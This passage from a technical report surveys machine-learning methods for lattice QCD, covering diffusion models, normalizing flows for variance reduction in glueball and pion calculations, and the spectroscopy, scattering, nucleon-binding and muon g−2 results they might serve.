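*Neural Field Transformations for Hybrid Monte Carlo* (2025) describes a version in which a neural network that respects gauge symmetry provides the map. Training uses configurations from ordinary HMC and minimizes the force on the links. Networks that used a wider neighborhood around each link worked better. In October 2026, *Towards Precision-Controlled Partonic Structures from First Principles* still treated four-dimensional SU(3) as a future extension of this work. Kanwar and colleagues caution that fewer updates are not enough, because the map also makes each update require more computation.

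### Diffusion models

Many AI image generators use diffusion models. To train one for gluon fields, physicists take configurations from HMC and add random noise until the links are completely disordered. A neural network learns the score, which is the direction in which the probability of a noisy field rises fastest. The computer can then start from disordered links and follow the score, with some added randomness, to a realistic field.

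The need for HMC samples could be a serious weakness, since HMC is slow on the fine grids where physicists want help. Ranner, Aarts and colleagues found a partial solution in *Sampling non-abelian lattice gauge theories with diffusion models* (2026), for a two-dimensional theory with the symmetry group U(2). They trained a diffusion model on 100,000 configurations at β = 2, then multiplied the score by β/2 to sample at larger values of β. The results agreed with exact solutions. To make the method exact, they added an accept-reject test based on the true action in the last 5 percent of the process.

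However, the slowdown partly returned, because although successive samples were independent, each one needed more steps as β increased. In four-dimensional SU(3) theory, Ranner and colleagues have so far offered only a proof of concept on a 4⁴ grid at β = 5, trained on 5,000 configurations. It reproduced the expected values of the plaquette and a larger loop, but they left the performance comparison to future work.

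In *Diffusion model for SU(N) gauge theories*, Komijani, Marinkovic and Turgut (2026) also generated four-dimensional SU(3) fields and compared them with HMC. At large β they had to add correction steps similar to the motion in HMC, which improved the samples but increased the computing time. After these two studies, Wenger's remark in April that diffusion models had worked only in two-dimensional gauge theories is out of date.

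Using a model at a new β without a correction can introduce errors. *Diffusion Models for SU(2) Lattice Gauge Theory in Two Dimensions* (Alharazin, Panteleeva and Sun, 2026) describes a model trained at β = 2 on an 8×8 grid. Its average plaquette was within 0.001 of the exact value for β between 1.5 and 2.5, but the error reached almost 0.06 over the wider range from 1 to 4.

### How the methods compare

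| Method | What makes it exact | Tests in four-dimensional SU(3) | Toward finer grids | Dynamical quarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flows from random links | Reweighting or accept-reject step | 4⁴ | ESS falls exponentially with grid size for a fixed design | Tested on 4⁴ |
| Stochastic flows | Weights from the work | Up to 50⁴, down to 0.03 fm | Steps grow as a⁻³ | Planned |
| Learned fixed-point action | HMC, then the continuum limit | Up to 18⁴, 0.08 to 0.15 fm in the main tests | Avoids the finest grids | Proposed |
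| HMC in learned coordinates | HMC's accept-reject step | Future work | Depends on the map and the cost per update | Not yet at this stage |
| Diffusion models | Accept-reject steps near the end | 4⁴ at β = 5 | More steps per sample in two dimensions | Open question |

According to Wenger, most of these methods have failed to reach large four-dimensional grids, and the notable exceptions are stochastic flows and fixed-point actions. He helped develop one of the two, but the grid sizes support his assessment. The claim in the MIT slides is easier to defend if "normalizing flows" includes stochastic flows, or if the goal is to reduce noise in measurements rather than generate fields from scratch.

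The table can't show which method is fastest. Bonanno and colleagues count updates for the squared topological charge, while Holland and colleagues report grid errors in other quantities and minutes per update on one processor. Ranner and colleagues found agreement for two kinds of loop in their four-dimensional diffusion test but don't report its speed. To rank the methods, physicists would need the total computing time, including training, that each takes to reach the same precision for the same quantity.

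## Getting more precision from the same samples

The only first-year goal in the MIT slides is to get smaller error bars from existing gluon fields. Detmold and Shanahan planned to use normalizing flows for "correlated sampling" of many quantities, and expected more than ten times the "precision" of the standard method. They took this number from *Variance reduction in lattice QCD observables via normalizing flows* (Abbott, Boyda and colleagues, 2026), which Shanahan had just written with seven colleagues.

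### Why measurements are noisy

Physicists calculate a particle's mass from a correlation function, C(t), which measures how strongly the field at one time is related to the field a time t later. It falls roughly as exp(−Et), where E is the energy of the lightest state involved. Heavier states also contribute at short times, so physicists want to measure C(t) at large t, but the signal there is tiny and often smaller than the noise.

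Kanwar and colleagues explain that for a proton or neutron, the signal falls as exp(−M_N t), where M_N is the particle's mass and t is the separation in time. The noise falls more slowly, as exp(−1.5 M_π t), where M_π is the much smaller mass of the pion. With the real masses, about 939 and 138 MeV, the relative error grows about 40-fold each time t increases by one femtometer (the time light takes to travel that distance). Offsetting that growth would take about 1,700 times as many configurations.

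### The derivative trick

Suppose physicists want the correlation between a quantity Q, measured at time 0, and another quantity O, measured at time t. They can add a small multiple of Q to the theory by changing the action to

S_λ(U) = S(U) − λQ(U)

If λ is positive, configurations with a large Q become slightly more likely. If O also tends to be large in those configurations, its average rises. The rate of change is

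d⟨O⟩/dλ = ⟨OQ⟩ − ⟨O⟩⟨Q⟩ at λ = 0

The right-hand side is the correlation function, so physicists can calculate it from how much O responds to a slight change in the theory.

The standard method in effect answers this question by reweighting. It keeps the original configurations and gives each one a weight of about 1 + λ(Q − ⟨Q⟩), so the response is the average of O(Q − ⟨Q⟩). But Q fluctuates a great deal from one configuration to the next, mostly for reasons unrelated to O. If the two are nearly independent, the variance is about Var(Q) × ⟨O²⟩, which does not shrink as t grows. The problem is severe for glueballs, particles made of gluons alone, because their signal quickly falls below the nearly constant noise.

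A toy example shows how to improve on the standard method. It replaces the gluon field with a single number, x, drawn from a bell curve with the action x²/2, and sets both O and Q equal to x. The right answer is 1. The standard method averages x², so a sample at 0.5 contributes 0.25 and a sample at 2 contributes 4. With 100 samples, the statistical error is about 0.14.

But the new action, x²/2 − λx, describes the same bell curve moved to the right by λ. Adding λ to every old sample therefore gives samples of the new theory, with no need for weights. O increases by exactly λ in every sample, so each one gives a rate of 1 and the statistical error is zero.

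### Using a flow to keep the weights near 1

Nobody knows the equivalent shift for QCD, so Abbott and colleagues train a flow to approximate it. The flow turns each configuration U into a slightly different one, V = f(U), and the estimate becomes

d⟨O⟩/dλ ≈ ⟨w(V) O(V) − O(U)⟩ / λ

The weight w(V) corrects the flow's mistakes and has an average of 1. A perfect flow would make it 1 for every configuration.

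The subtraction, called correlated sampling in the slides, removes noise because U and V are nearly the same field and fluctuate together. Suppose two averages each have an error of 0.01. If they are independent, their difference has an error of 0.014. If their correlation is 0.999, that error falls to about 0.0004.

*Applications of flow models to the generation of correlated lattice QCD ensembles* (Abbott, Botev and colleagues, 2024) compared the flow with two older ways of calculating such a difference. Reweighting keeps the fluctuations correlated but works only for a tiny λ, so the difference to measure is very small. Separate simulations of the two theories allow a larger λ but lose the correlation. A flow can keep the fluctuations correlated at a larger λ.

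Since the two theories are so similar, the effective sample size (ESS) is a poor guide to how much the flow helps. In the March 2026 test with gluons only, the ESS was 99.6 percent with the flow, but it was already 89 percent without it. Abbott and colleagues therefore use

ℰ² = (1/ESS − 1) / λ²

which measures how much the weights vary for a given change in the theory. At λ = 0.002 it was about 31,000 without the flow and 950 with it. The ratio predicts a variance reduction of about 32. The measured reduction was about 50, so the prediction gave the right order of magnitude.

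The same formula explains why the method works much better on large grids than flows that generate fields from scratch. For a small λ, ℰ² grows in proportion to the number of grid points both with and without the flow, so the ratio between the two stays about the same. Abbott and colleagues confirmed this for glueballs. They applied one flow to grids from 4³×32 to 16³×32 points, and the variance reduction stayed roughly constant.

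### An added term with an average of zero

Using a finite λ introduces a small bias, because it gives the average slope between two theories instead of the slope at λ = 0. Abbott and colleagues remove the bias by linearizing the flow. They write V = exp(λF)U, where F describes the direction in which the flow moves each link, and keep only the terms proportional to λ. The estimate is then

⟨O(Q − ⟨Q⟩)⟩ + ⟨KO⟩

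with

KO = (∇·F − F·∇S) O + F·∇O

The first average is the standard estimate. In the added term, ∇·F measures how much the flow stretches the space of possible fields, and F·∇S and F·∇O measure how fast the action and O change along the flow.

The average of KO is exactly zero for any smooth F. Multiplied by exp(−S), KO is a total derivative, so its integral over all fields vanishes because the space of link matrices has no boundary. A badly trained flow can therefore make the result noisier, but it cannot shift the average. In the toy example, F is 1 and KO is 1 − x². Adding this to the standard x² gives 1 for every sample.

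Statisticians call such a term a control variate. Bedaque and Oh (2023), in *Leveraging neural control variates for enhanced precision in lattice field theory*, give the effect of subtracting a function f with zero average:

Var(O − f) = Var(O) + ⟨f²⟩ − 2⟨Of⟩

The variance falls only if f follows the fluctuations of O closely enough for the last term to outweigh the noise f adds. Lawrence notes that every observable has a perfect control variate, which would remove all its noise, but finding it is hard.

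Neural networks can search for one directly, but Kanwar and colleagues warn of overfitting. A lattice group may have only 1,000 to 10,000 configurations, far fewer than the number of adjustable settings in the network. The network can then fit fluctuations specific to those configurations and fail on others. Training a flow on a small grid should reduce this danger, since researchers can keep generating new samples there with little computing time.

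Butti, Catumba and colleagues (2026), in *A variational framework for variance reduction in lattice field theory*, derive the same kind of estimator independently of the MIT group's code. They also show that flows and an older method based on random walks are two ways of solving the same equation. Their tests use a simple theory with one number per grid point. Without interactions, where the ideal shift is as simple as in the toy example, the variance fell by six to eight orders of magnitude. With weak interactions, it fell by a factor of about 100, and at the strongest setting the reduction was marginal. Part of the difficulty was the noise added by estimating ∇·F with random numbers. The layers that Abbott and colleagues use allow an exact calculation.

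Linearizing also saves work when physicists study many Q's. With a finite λ, each Q needs its own set of altered fields and new quark propagators calculated on all of them. The linearized method uses only the original fields, so it can reuse propagators from other measurements. For one or two Q's, the finite version may be simpler. In the glueball tests with gluons only, the two versions gave indistinguishable results.

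### The glueball tests

For the theory with gluons only, Abbott and colleagues trained a flow on a 4³×32 grid for about 10,000 steps, which took about 3,000 GPU-hours. They then applied it to 3,200 configurations on a 16³×32 grid. The variance of the glueball correlation function fell by a factor of about 50 at every time separation, and the signal remained visible for two more time steps.

The gain carried over to a quantity closer to a mass. From the correlation function at one and two time steps, they calculated

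a m_eff = −log[C(2a) / C(a)]

The result was 1.695(23) with the flow and 1.48(15) without it. The digits in parentheses give the errors, 0.023 and 0.15, so the flow reduced the error by a factor of 6.5 and the variance by a factor of about 40. The standard method would need about 136,000 configurations to reach the same error. The two values differ by about 1.4 times their combined error, so they are statistically consistent. Heavier states still contribute at such short times, so neither value is the true glueball mass.

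Most of the remaining noise came from the weights. When Abbott and colleagues left them out, the correlation function became much more precise but increasingly wrong at large t. The flow had learned the short-distance behavior well and the long-distance behavior less well, so a better flow could reduce the noise further.

The second test used QCD with two kinds of quark, a lattice spacing of about 0.077 fm and a pion mass of about 600 MeV. The researchers trained the gluon-only flow for another 1,000 steps instead of starting again. Each step took about ten times as much computation as before, so the extra training took about as long as the original.

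Including quarks means also estimating the ratio of the quark determinants for V and U on the larger grid, which adds noise to the weights. The variance of the correlation function fell by a factor of only 5 to 10, and a second flow, for the pseudofermions, lowered it by about another 20 percent. The paper's headline range of 10 to 60 slightly overstates this reduction. The effective mass was 1.26(15) with the standard method and 1.193(33) with both flows, so its variance fell by a factor of about 20.

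### How much of a pion's momentum gluons carry

The method has been more useful, so far, for studying the inside of a particle. When a pion moves fast, its quarks carry part of its momentum and its gluons carry the rest. Physicists can calculate the gluons' share, ⟨x⟩_g, by choosing a Q that compares plaquettes extending in time with those extending only in space. They then measure how the pion's mass responds:

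dM_π/dλ = −(3/2) M_π ⟨x⟩_g

This calculation uses the Feynman–Hellmann theorem, which relates the change in a particle's energy to the average of Q inside the particle. If gluons carried half the momentum, a λ of 0.002 would lower the mass by only 0.15 percent. Two independent simulations would need extremely small errors to detect that change, so correlated samples are especially valuable. The resulting gluon share is a "bare" value, which physicists must convert before comparing it with experiments.

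The group has now done this calculation three times under increasingly realistic conditions:

| Date | Grid | Pion mass | Quark pairs included | Variance reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8³×16 | 1,200 MeV | No | More than 20 |
| 2025 | 12³×24 | 540 MeV | Two kinds of quark | About 5 to 10 |
| March 2026 | 16³×32 | 540 MeV | Two kinds of quark | About 10 |

The 2025 entry is the noise-reduction task in the progress report by Abbott and colleagues. The 2026 calculation used 8,576 configurations and a flow trained on a grid of 4⁴ points. The measurement grid was 512 times larger. The benefit persisted at the larger size, even though the effective sample size dropped from 99.94 percent to 65 percent (69 percent with a pseudofermion flow).

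### What remains after the costs

Abbott and colleagues compared the computing time needed to reach the same precision in their three March calculations, leaving out training.

| Calculation | Variance reduction | Factor by which error bars shrink | Computing time for equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glueballs, gluons only | About 50 | About 7 | About 5 times more |
| Glueballs in QCD | About 10 | About 3 | About the same |
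| Gluon momentum in the pion | About 10 | About 3 | About 8 times less |

The glueball calculations gain less because they insert Q at a single time. To use all the data, the computer has to repeat the procedure, including the flow, for each of the 32 time steps. In the theory without quarks, generating and measuring configurations takes so little computing that this extra work makes up most of the computation. The flow could still be useful there, because glueball studies may use 10 million configurations, and reducing that number makes the data much easier to store and move.

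For the pion, Q covers all times at once, so the computer applies the flow only once per configuration. It also has to calculate quark propagators on the altered fields, but it can start from the solutions for the original fields. This makes the calculation only 30 to 50 percent longer. The gain is close to 10 if generating configurations takes most of the computing time and about 7 if measurement does.

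Abbott and colleagues call the computing time for training negligible, which may be too optimistic for the pion calculation. Training took about 4,000 GPU-hours. If the computing time per configuration in their 2025 report grows in proportion to the number of grid points, the standard method would take about 9,000 GPU-hours for 8,576 configurations of the 2026 size. Including the training would then lower the net gain from 8 to about 6, which is still a large reduction in computing time.

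### Putting both quantities into the action

The derivative trick leaves some noise even if the flow is perfect, because it puts only Q into the action and still measures O on each field. In the toy example, suppose O is x³ instead of x. The perfect shift then gives 3x² for each sample, which has the right average, 3, but varies from one sample to the next.

In June 2026, Abbott, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the generating functional for variance reduction in lattice QCD*, avoided this by putting both quantities into the action, with separate strengths λ₁ and λ₂. They get the correlation function from the weights alone:

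C(t) ≈ (⟨w₁₂⟩ − ⟨w₁⟩⟨w₂⟩) / (λ₁λ₂)

Here w₁ and w₂ are the weights with one quantity added, and w₁₂ is the weight with both. Unlike the weights above, these are not rescaled to average 1, because their averages contain the answer. A perfect flow would give every configuration the same weight, which would eliminate the noise. Such a flow exists under mild conditions, but flows used in practice can only approximate it.

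Abbott and colleagues trained a single flow for a plaquette quantity at time 0, because training a new one for every pair of times would take too much computing. They then shifted it to other times and applied two copies in succession. This leaves out part of the ideal transformation, but the weights correct for that, and the missing part should be small when the two times are far apart.

In glueball calculations without quarks on a 16³×32 grid, the variance fell by a factor of more than 1,000, and the signal remained visible for about four more time steps. In QCD, with 1,000 configurations and a pion mass of about 600 MeV, the variance fell by a factor of more than 100. Larger flows worked better in a simpler test that measured the average of a single plaquette quantity. The best flow in that test reduced the variance by a factor of 54 on an 8³×32 grid and 53 on a 16³×32 grid, which is further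 evidence that the gain does not depend on volume.

These are the method's most impressive results so far, but they cover only variance. The group did not compare total computing times, and in March the extra computing time had canceled the entire gain for QCD glueballs. If the new method required about as much extra work as the old one, a 100-fold reduction in variance would leave a net gain of about 10-fold.

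### The "10x precision" target

The slides do not define precision. Statisticians often use the word for the inverse of the variance, and in that sense the tenfold target roughly matches the March paper, which reports that variance fell by factors of 10 to 60. In everyday use, ten times the precision means error bars one-tenth as large, which requires cutting the variance by a factor of 100. The March results would not support that claim, because they shrink error bars only by factors of about 3 to 8.

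The June results reach the target for one correlation function in QCD. Detmold and Shanahan could not have relied on these results in March, but the target now looks more realistic than it did then. A stricter test would fix the computing time instead of the number of configurations. The pion calculation's net gain of 8 would then shrink error bars by a factor of about 2.8.

The harder part of the goal may be the "broad class of observables". In 2024, the same approach reduced the variance by a factor of only 1.5 to 2 when calculating how several quantities change with the quark mass, and by about 2.4 in a calculation that helps with the continuum limit. The large gains since then have all been for gluonic quantities, where Q depends only on the gluon field. Many of the most important measurements in lattice QCD involve quark operators, such as the currents through which quarks interact with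 light. Abbott and colleagues expect extending the method to these operators to be straightforward in principle, but say it will need new kinds of flow layers. In June they added that quark operators and larger loops may be harder for their present networks to learn.

Flows may also help calculate electromagnetic corrections, which matter for precise tests of the Standard Model. Hermansson-Truedsson and Kanwar (2026), in *Normalizing flows for all-orders QED corrections in lattice field theory*, trained flows that turn on the electric charge in a theory where it was previously zero. The method can use existing configurations. The flows greatly reduced the noise and still worked on grids up to four times longer in each direction than those used for training. So far, the tests involve a simple charged particle without spin, not quarks and gluons.

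The QCD tests also used smaller grids than current large calculations, and quarks heavier than real ones. A 16³×32 grid has about 131,000 points, compared with 10 million to a billion in current work. The gain was roughly constant on different volumes, which is a good reason to expect the method to work on larger grids. It is less certain to work with lighter quarks, because the random estimates of the determinant ratio may become noisier. The tests had pions of 540 to 600 MeV. Since the square of the pion's mass is roughly proportional to the mass of the light quarks, those quarks were about 15 to 19 times heavier than real ones.

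Even if all these extensions succeed, correlated sampling will not remove critical slowing down, because HMC or another algorithm still has to generate the original configurations. If the topological charge is frozen in those configurations, a flow that changes each field only slightly will not unfreeze it, and the average will still be biased even though its error bar is smaller.

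## How simulated quarks yield particle masses and collisions

Colin Morningstar works on the stage after sampling. He and his collaborators use a finished set of gluon fields to calculate the masses of particles, how they scatter off one another and how quickly the unstable ones decay. The project's AI methods apply to two parts of this work, the study of glueballs and the smoothing of gluon fields, but they leave some of its hardest problems unsolved.

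### Reading an energy from a slope

To study a particle, physicists write down an operator, a combination of quark fields or gluon links with the particle's spin, charge and other properties. With t counted in time steps, its correlation function C(t) eventually falls as exp(−Et), so two neighboring points give the energy:

E = ln[C(t) / C(t+1)]

If C(t) is 0.500 at one step and 0.364 at the next, the energy E is ln(0.500/0.364), or about 0.318 per step. To convert this to MeV, physicists multiply by 197.3 MeV·fm and divide by the length of a step. With steps of 0.039 fm, E is about 1,610 MeV, which is the particle's mass if C(t) describes a single particle at rest.

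The value of 0.318 in the example comes from *The glueball spectrum from an anisotropic lattice study* (Morningstar and Peardon, 1999), which reports it for the lightest glueball on the study's finest grid. Morningstar and Peardon simulated the theory without quarks, on grids of 6³×30 to 15³×45 points spaced 0.12 to 0.39 fm apart in space and three or five times closer in time. The coarse spacing in space reduced the computing needed, and the short time steps gave more points on the curve before the signal disappeared. The whole study ran on ordinary workstations.

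Morningstar and Peardon also had to rule out other states that can have the same properties as a single glueball. A periodic box can contain pairs of glueballs, or strings of gluon field that wrap around it. The energies of these states depend strongly on the size of the box, so they repeated one calculation in a box 1.32 fm across instead of 1.76 fm. Almost all the energies stayed the same. After extrapolating to the continuum, they identified 13 glueballs, and two more tentatively. The lightest three had masses of 1,730, 2,400 and 2,590 MeV, with uncertainties of about 5 percent.

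Experimenters have not conclusively identified a glueball. *Glueball spectrum from N_f=2 lattice QCD study on anisotropic lattices* (2017) names the particle f₀(1710) as a good candidate for the lightest one. Glueballs can mix with particles made of quarks and decay into them, so a calculation without quarks cannot settle whether f₀(1710) is the lightest glueball.

Glueballs are also the main test case for the project's noise-reduction method. Because the signal decays exponentially at a rate of 0.318 per step, keeping the same relative error for one more step takes about 1.9 times as many configurations. If the 50-fold reduction in variance from flows also held on the 1999 grid, the signal would stay visible for about six more steps, or 0.24 fm.

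### Stout smearing and flow layers

An operator made from the raw links responds strongly to short-wavelength fluctuations, which contribute mostly to heavier states. Physicists therefore first smooth, or "smear", the links by mixing each one with nearby paths that have the same endpoints. A sum of SU(3) matrices is generally not an SU(3) matrix, so older methods applied an abrupt correction to force the result back into SU(3). That correction made smeared links hard to use in the action, because HMC needs the action's slope.

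In 2004, Morningstar and Peardon, in *Analytic Smearing of SU(3) Link Variables in Lattice QCD*, proposed a method that avoids the correction. They called the results "stout links":

U′ = exp(iQ) U

To find Q, the computer adds up the small closed loops that pass through the link and multiplies them by an adjustable weight. It then keeps only the part of the sum that makes exp(iQ) an SU(3) matrix. The new link varies smoothly with the old ones and respects gauge symmetry. Physicists can repeat the step any number of times, and each round brings in longer paths.

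The flows in the noise-reduction work have a very similar form. Abbott and colleagues write the altered field as exp(λF)U, where F also depends on nearby loops. Multiplying by an exponential is a natural way to change a link while keeping it in SU(3), so the resemblance does not show that one method came from the other. The two are, however, connected mathematically through the gradient flow, a common way to smooth gluon fields. *Comparison of topological charge definitions in Lattice QCD* (2017) describes the gradient flow as a continuous version of stout smearing, and Lüscher's trivializing map, the forerunner of today's flows, reduces to a gradient flow in its simplest approximation.

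Smearing and flows have different purposes. Physicists usually choose one or two smearing weights by hand and change all the links at once, whereas a flow has many trained weights and changes only some of the links in each layer. Smearing needs no Jacobian when physicists use it only to build operators, because the original configurations keep their probabilities.

### Separating the states

An operator never creates only one state. Suppose the two lowest states have energies of 0.30 and 0.60, and an operator creates them with strengths of 1 and 0.5. Its correlation function is

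C(t) = exp(−0.30t) + 0.25 exp(−0.60t)

The slope between t = 1 and t = 2 gives an energy of 0.34, which is 14 percent too high. The slope between t = 5 and t = 6 gives 0.31. Using later times would make the estimate more accurate, but by then the noise may be too large to measure the signal.

With a second operator, physicists can measure the energies of both states. If the second operator creates the lighter state with a strength of 0.5 and the heavier one with a strength of 1, subtracting half of it from the first operator cancels the heavier state exactly. Subtracting half of the first from the second cancels the lighter one.

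Nobody knows the strengths in advance, but the computer can work out the right combinations from the correlations between all pairs of operators. These form a matrix, C(t), and the computer solves

C(t_d) v = λ C(t₀) v

for two chosen times, t₀ and t_d. Each solution v is a recipe for mixing the operators, and λ is approximately exp[−E(t_d − t₀)].

Morningstar (2025), in *Low-lying baryon resonances from lattice QCD*, shows the benefit with an invented spectrum of 200 states and 12 operators. After 30 time steps, most of the energies were still clearly wrong when he used the eigenvalues of C(t) alone, but the lower ones were already right when he also used the matrix at t₀ = 10. He recommends using about one and a half times as many operators as energies wanted.

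Flows could be harder to use in full spectroscopy, which can involve many operators. For their glueball study, Morningstar and Peardon started with 24 operators for nearly every type of state, combining several loop shapes with six kinds of smearing. Abbott and colleagues tailor a flow to a particular quantity, so a matrix of correlations among 24 operators might require many flows or a more flexible one. Many of the best operators are large or heavily smeared loops, and Abbott's group expects larger loops to be harder for its networks to learn.

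### Quarks that start anywhere

To study a collision, physicists need operators that create two particles with definite momenta. For one particle, they can start the quarks at a single grid point, because every point is equivalent. Two particles can be at any distance from each other, so the calculation needs quark propagators from every point in space at the starting time. Some correlation functions also include quarks that start and end at the later time.

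The first practical method was distillation, which smears the quark fields until only the smoothest patterns remain at each time. The computer then solves one linear system for each pattern, time and spin component. A 24³×128 grid with 112 patterns at each of 128 times and four spin components requires 57,344 solutions per configuration. A 32³×256 grid requires 270,336, partly because the number of patterns grows with the volume.

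In *Improved stochastic estimation of quark propagation with Laplacian Heaviside smearing*, Morningstar, Bulava and colleagues (2011) reduced both figures to 1,664. Their method, stochastic LapH, starts the quarks from random mixtures of the smooth patterns instead of treating each pattern separately. The mixing adds noise, so the researchers divide the patterns into groups that cannot add noise to one another. They tested the method on 24³×128 grids with pion masses of about 390 and 240 MeV.

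The method works because the propagators only have to be accurate relative to the noise from the gluon fields. In a test with a proton or neutron operator, the total error was 1.31 times the minimum set by the gluon fields on a 16³ spatial grid and 1.32 times on a 20³ grid. The larger grid had twice as many patterns but needed no more solutions.

A flow that reduced only the gluon noise would leave the noise from the random mixtures. An error of 1.32 times the minimum means a squared error of 1.74 times its minimum, of which 1 comes from the gluon fields and 0.74 from the random mixtures. If a flow cut the gluon part to a tenth, the total would fall by about half, to 0.84. To get the full benefit, physicists would have to solve for more propagators or find a way to cancel the random part too.

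### From energies in a box to collisions

Most hadrons are resonances, particles that decay almost as soon as they form. Experimenters recognize them from the way other particles scatter at certain energies. A lattice calculation cannot show these collisions directly because it uses imaginary time and a small box. But in 1991 Martin Lüscher worked out how to get the same information from the energies of two particles in the box.

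The idea is easiest to see in one dimension. Two particles on a ring of length L can only have momenta whose waves fit around it. Without forces, the momentum p of each particle has to satisfy pL = 2πn, where n is a whole number, in units where Planck's constant divided by 2π is 1. A force between the particles shifts their wave by an angle δ, the phase shift, and the condition becomes

pL + 2δ(p) = 2πn

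For a box of width L = 4 fm and n = 1, the momentum without forces is 310 MeV. If the lattice energy corresponds to a momentum of 280 MeV, the phase shift δ is about 17 degrees, which is positive because the force is attractive. Physicists repeat this for other energies, boxes and total momenta to find how δ changes with energy. At a simple resonance, δ rises through 90 degrees as the energy increases, and a steeper rise means a longer-lived particle.

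In three dimensions, the cubic box mixes waves with different angular momenta, and a collision can also turn one pair of particles into another. The condition then involves two matrices:

det[K⁻¹(E) − B(E)] = 0

K describes the collision, and B depends on the box's size and the total momentum. One energy gives only one equation, which is not enough to determine a whole matrix, so physicists choose a formula for K with a few adjustable numbers and fit it to many energies at once.

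The standard version of the method applies only at energies too low to produce a third particle. *Phenomenology of light baryon resonances* (2025) points out that artificially heavy pions can help, because producing an extra pion then takes more energy.

### The Δ and the Λ(1405)

Morningstar reviews two resonances that his collaborations studied this way. Both studies used the same ensemble, with a grid of 64³×128 points, a spacing of about 0.063 fm and a pion mass of about 200 MeV. The grid is open at both ends in time as a remedy for topological freezing. Bonanno and colleagues use the same remedy but confine it to a small patch.

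The Δ is a short-lived relative of the proton that decays into a nucleon (a proton or neutron) and a pion. Using 2,000 configurations, the team found a mass of 6.290(18) times the pion mass, or roughly 1,280 MeV. The real mass is about 1,232 MeV, and a somewhat higher value is reasonable because the simulated quarks were heavier than real ones. For pions and nucleons at very low energy, however, the team found stronger scattering in the charge combination where experiments have found, and the simplest theory predicts, weaker scattering.

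A different group studied the Δ with realistic quark masses and a lattice spacing of 0.08 fm. It found a mass of 1,269 ± 45 MeV, where the uncertainty is the total, and a width of 144 ± 181 MeV. The width is the spread in the particle's energy, and a larger width means a shorter life. Calculations with realistic quark masses are therefore possible, but the uncertainty in this width is larger than the width itself, so the result barely constrains how long the Δ lives.

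The Λ(1405) is a heavier resonance that contains a strange quark. Physicists have disagreed for decades about whether it is one particle or two overlapping ones. In *Two-pole nature of the Λ(1405) from lattice QCD* (2023), Bulava, Cid-Mora, Morningstar and colleagues calculated how two pairs of particles scatter in this energy range and turn into each other. One pair is a pion and a Σ (a baryon with one strange quark), and the other is an antikaon and a nucleon.

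They fitted a formula for the amplitude, which gives the strength of scattering, to 15 energy levels and then extended it to complex energies. A pole, which is a point where the amplitude becomes infinite, corresponds to a particle or something close to one. They found poles at 1392 MeV and 1455 MeV, each with an uncertainty of about 20 MeV. The upper pole is a resonance with a width of about 23 MeV. The lower pole is a virtual state, which means the attraction between the pion and the Σ is almost strong enough to bind them.

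The strongest evidence for two poles is that every formula the team tried produced both, including some that could have produced one or none. *Pole trajectories of the Λ(1405) helps establish its dynamical nature* (2024) also found two poles when it combined these energies with experimental data and a theory of how the poles move as the quark masses change. Because it used the same energies, it is not an independent lattice calculation. The original study used one lattice spacing and one box size, and the team still planned to test the effects of both and to use realistic quark masses.

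### Do two nucleons stick together?

A proton and a neutron can form a deuteron, the simplest nucleus with more than one particle. Lattice physicists have disagreed for more than a decade about whether such a pair would stay together if quarks were much heavier. Some groups, including one that Detmold belonged to, reported deeply bound pairs, while others found none.

Bulava, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Di-nucleons do not form bound states at heavy pion mass*, tried to settle the question by applying the competing methods to the same gluon fields. The team, which again included Morningstar, used 1,490 configurations on a 48³×96 grid, with a spacing of 0.086 fm and a pion mass of about 714 MeV. They ruled out a bound deuteron by at least 5 standard deviations and a bound pair of neutrons by at least 2.5.

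They blamed the earlier results on using different operators at the two ends of the correlation function. With the same operator at both ends, every state adds a positive amount. With different operators, some contributions can be negative and partly cancel the others, so the slope can look constant at an energy that doesn't match any real state.

Detmold, Grebe and colleagues (2026) were more cautious in *Excited-state uncertainties in lattice-QCD calculations of hadron masses and scattering phase shifts*. They used 16,368 configurations with a pion mass of about 800 MeV and calculated upper and lower limits for each energy. Without assumptions about which states exist, the limits were about 0.5 percent from the central value. Neighboring energy levels in the box are only about 0.3 percent apart, so these limits are too wide to separate them. When they assumed that the operators had missed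 no low-lying state, the limits narrowed to about 0.1 percent. They found no evidence for a bound pair but did not exclude one.

The leader of the Genesis project and one of its members have therefore published different conclusions about a basic question in their field. Neither group found a bound pair, so their results are compatible if the main difference is the stricter standard of proof. Detmold had already described the dispute as one of "interpretation (not data)" in a 2022 talk, *Computational QCD*. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Two-nucleon systems at mπ ≈ 292 MeV from lattice QCD*, used a pion mass closer to the real one and found virtual states instead of bound ones for both kinds of pair.

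### What precision did for the muon

The muon, a heavier relative of the electron, shows how much a more precise lattice calculation can change. It behaves like a tiny magnet with a strength, g, slightly larger than 2. Physicists express the excess as a = (g − 2)/2. If a precise measurement of this value disagreed with the Standard Model's prediction, undiscovered particles could be the reason.

The largest uncertainty in the prediction comes from quarks. A photon near the muon can briefly turn into a quark-antiquark pair, which slightly changes the muon's magnetism. For its 2020 prediction, the Muon g−2 Theory Initiative, an international group of physicists, calculated this effect from measurements of electrons colliding with positrons. A newer experiment then produced results that conflicted with the earlier measurements. In its 2025 white paper, the group instead used an average of lattice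 results, which raised the calculated effect by about 3 percent. Aida El Khadra, who was on the Genesis team's March list, has chaired the group.

Fermilab's Muon g−2 experiment announced its final measurement in June 2025.

| Result | a, in units of 10⁻¹¹ | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 prediction | 116,591,810 | 43 |
| 2025 prediction | 116,592,033 | 62 |
| Fermilab's final measurement | 116,592,070.5 | 14.8 |

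The measurement differs from the 2020 prediction by 5.7 times their combined uncertainty, which would be strong evidence for new physics if that prediction were right. It differs from the 2025 prediction by only 0.6 times their combined uncertainty. The change in prediction does not explain why the older collision data disagree with the lattice, and the 2025 prediction is less precise than the 2020 one.

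The prediction is now about four times less precise than the measurement, almost entirely because of this quark contribution. Lattice groups know the contribution to about 0.9 percent and would need about 0.2 percent to match the experiment. They calculate it by summing a correlation function of the quarks' electric current over all times. The noise is worst at large times, where two-pion states dominate, so some groups reconstruct that part from energies found using a matrix of operators. Finer grids would also improve the precision.

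### Limits that faster sampling would not remove

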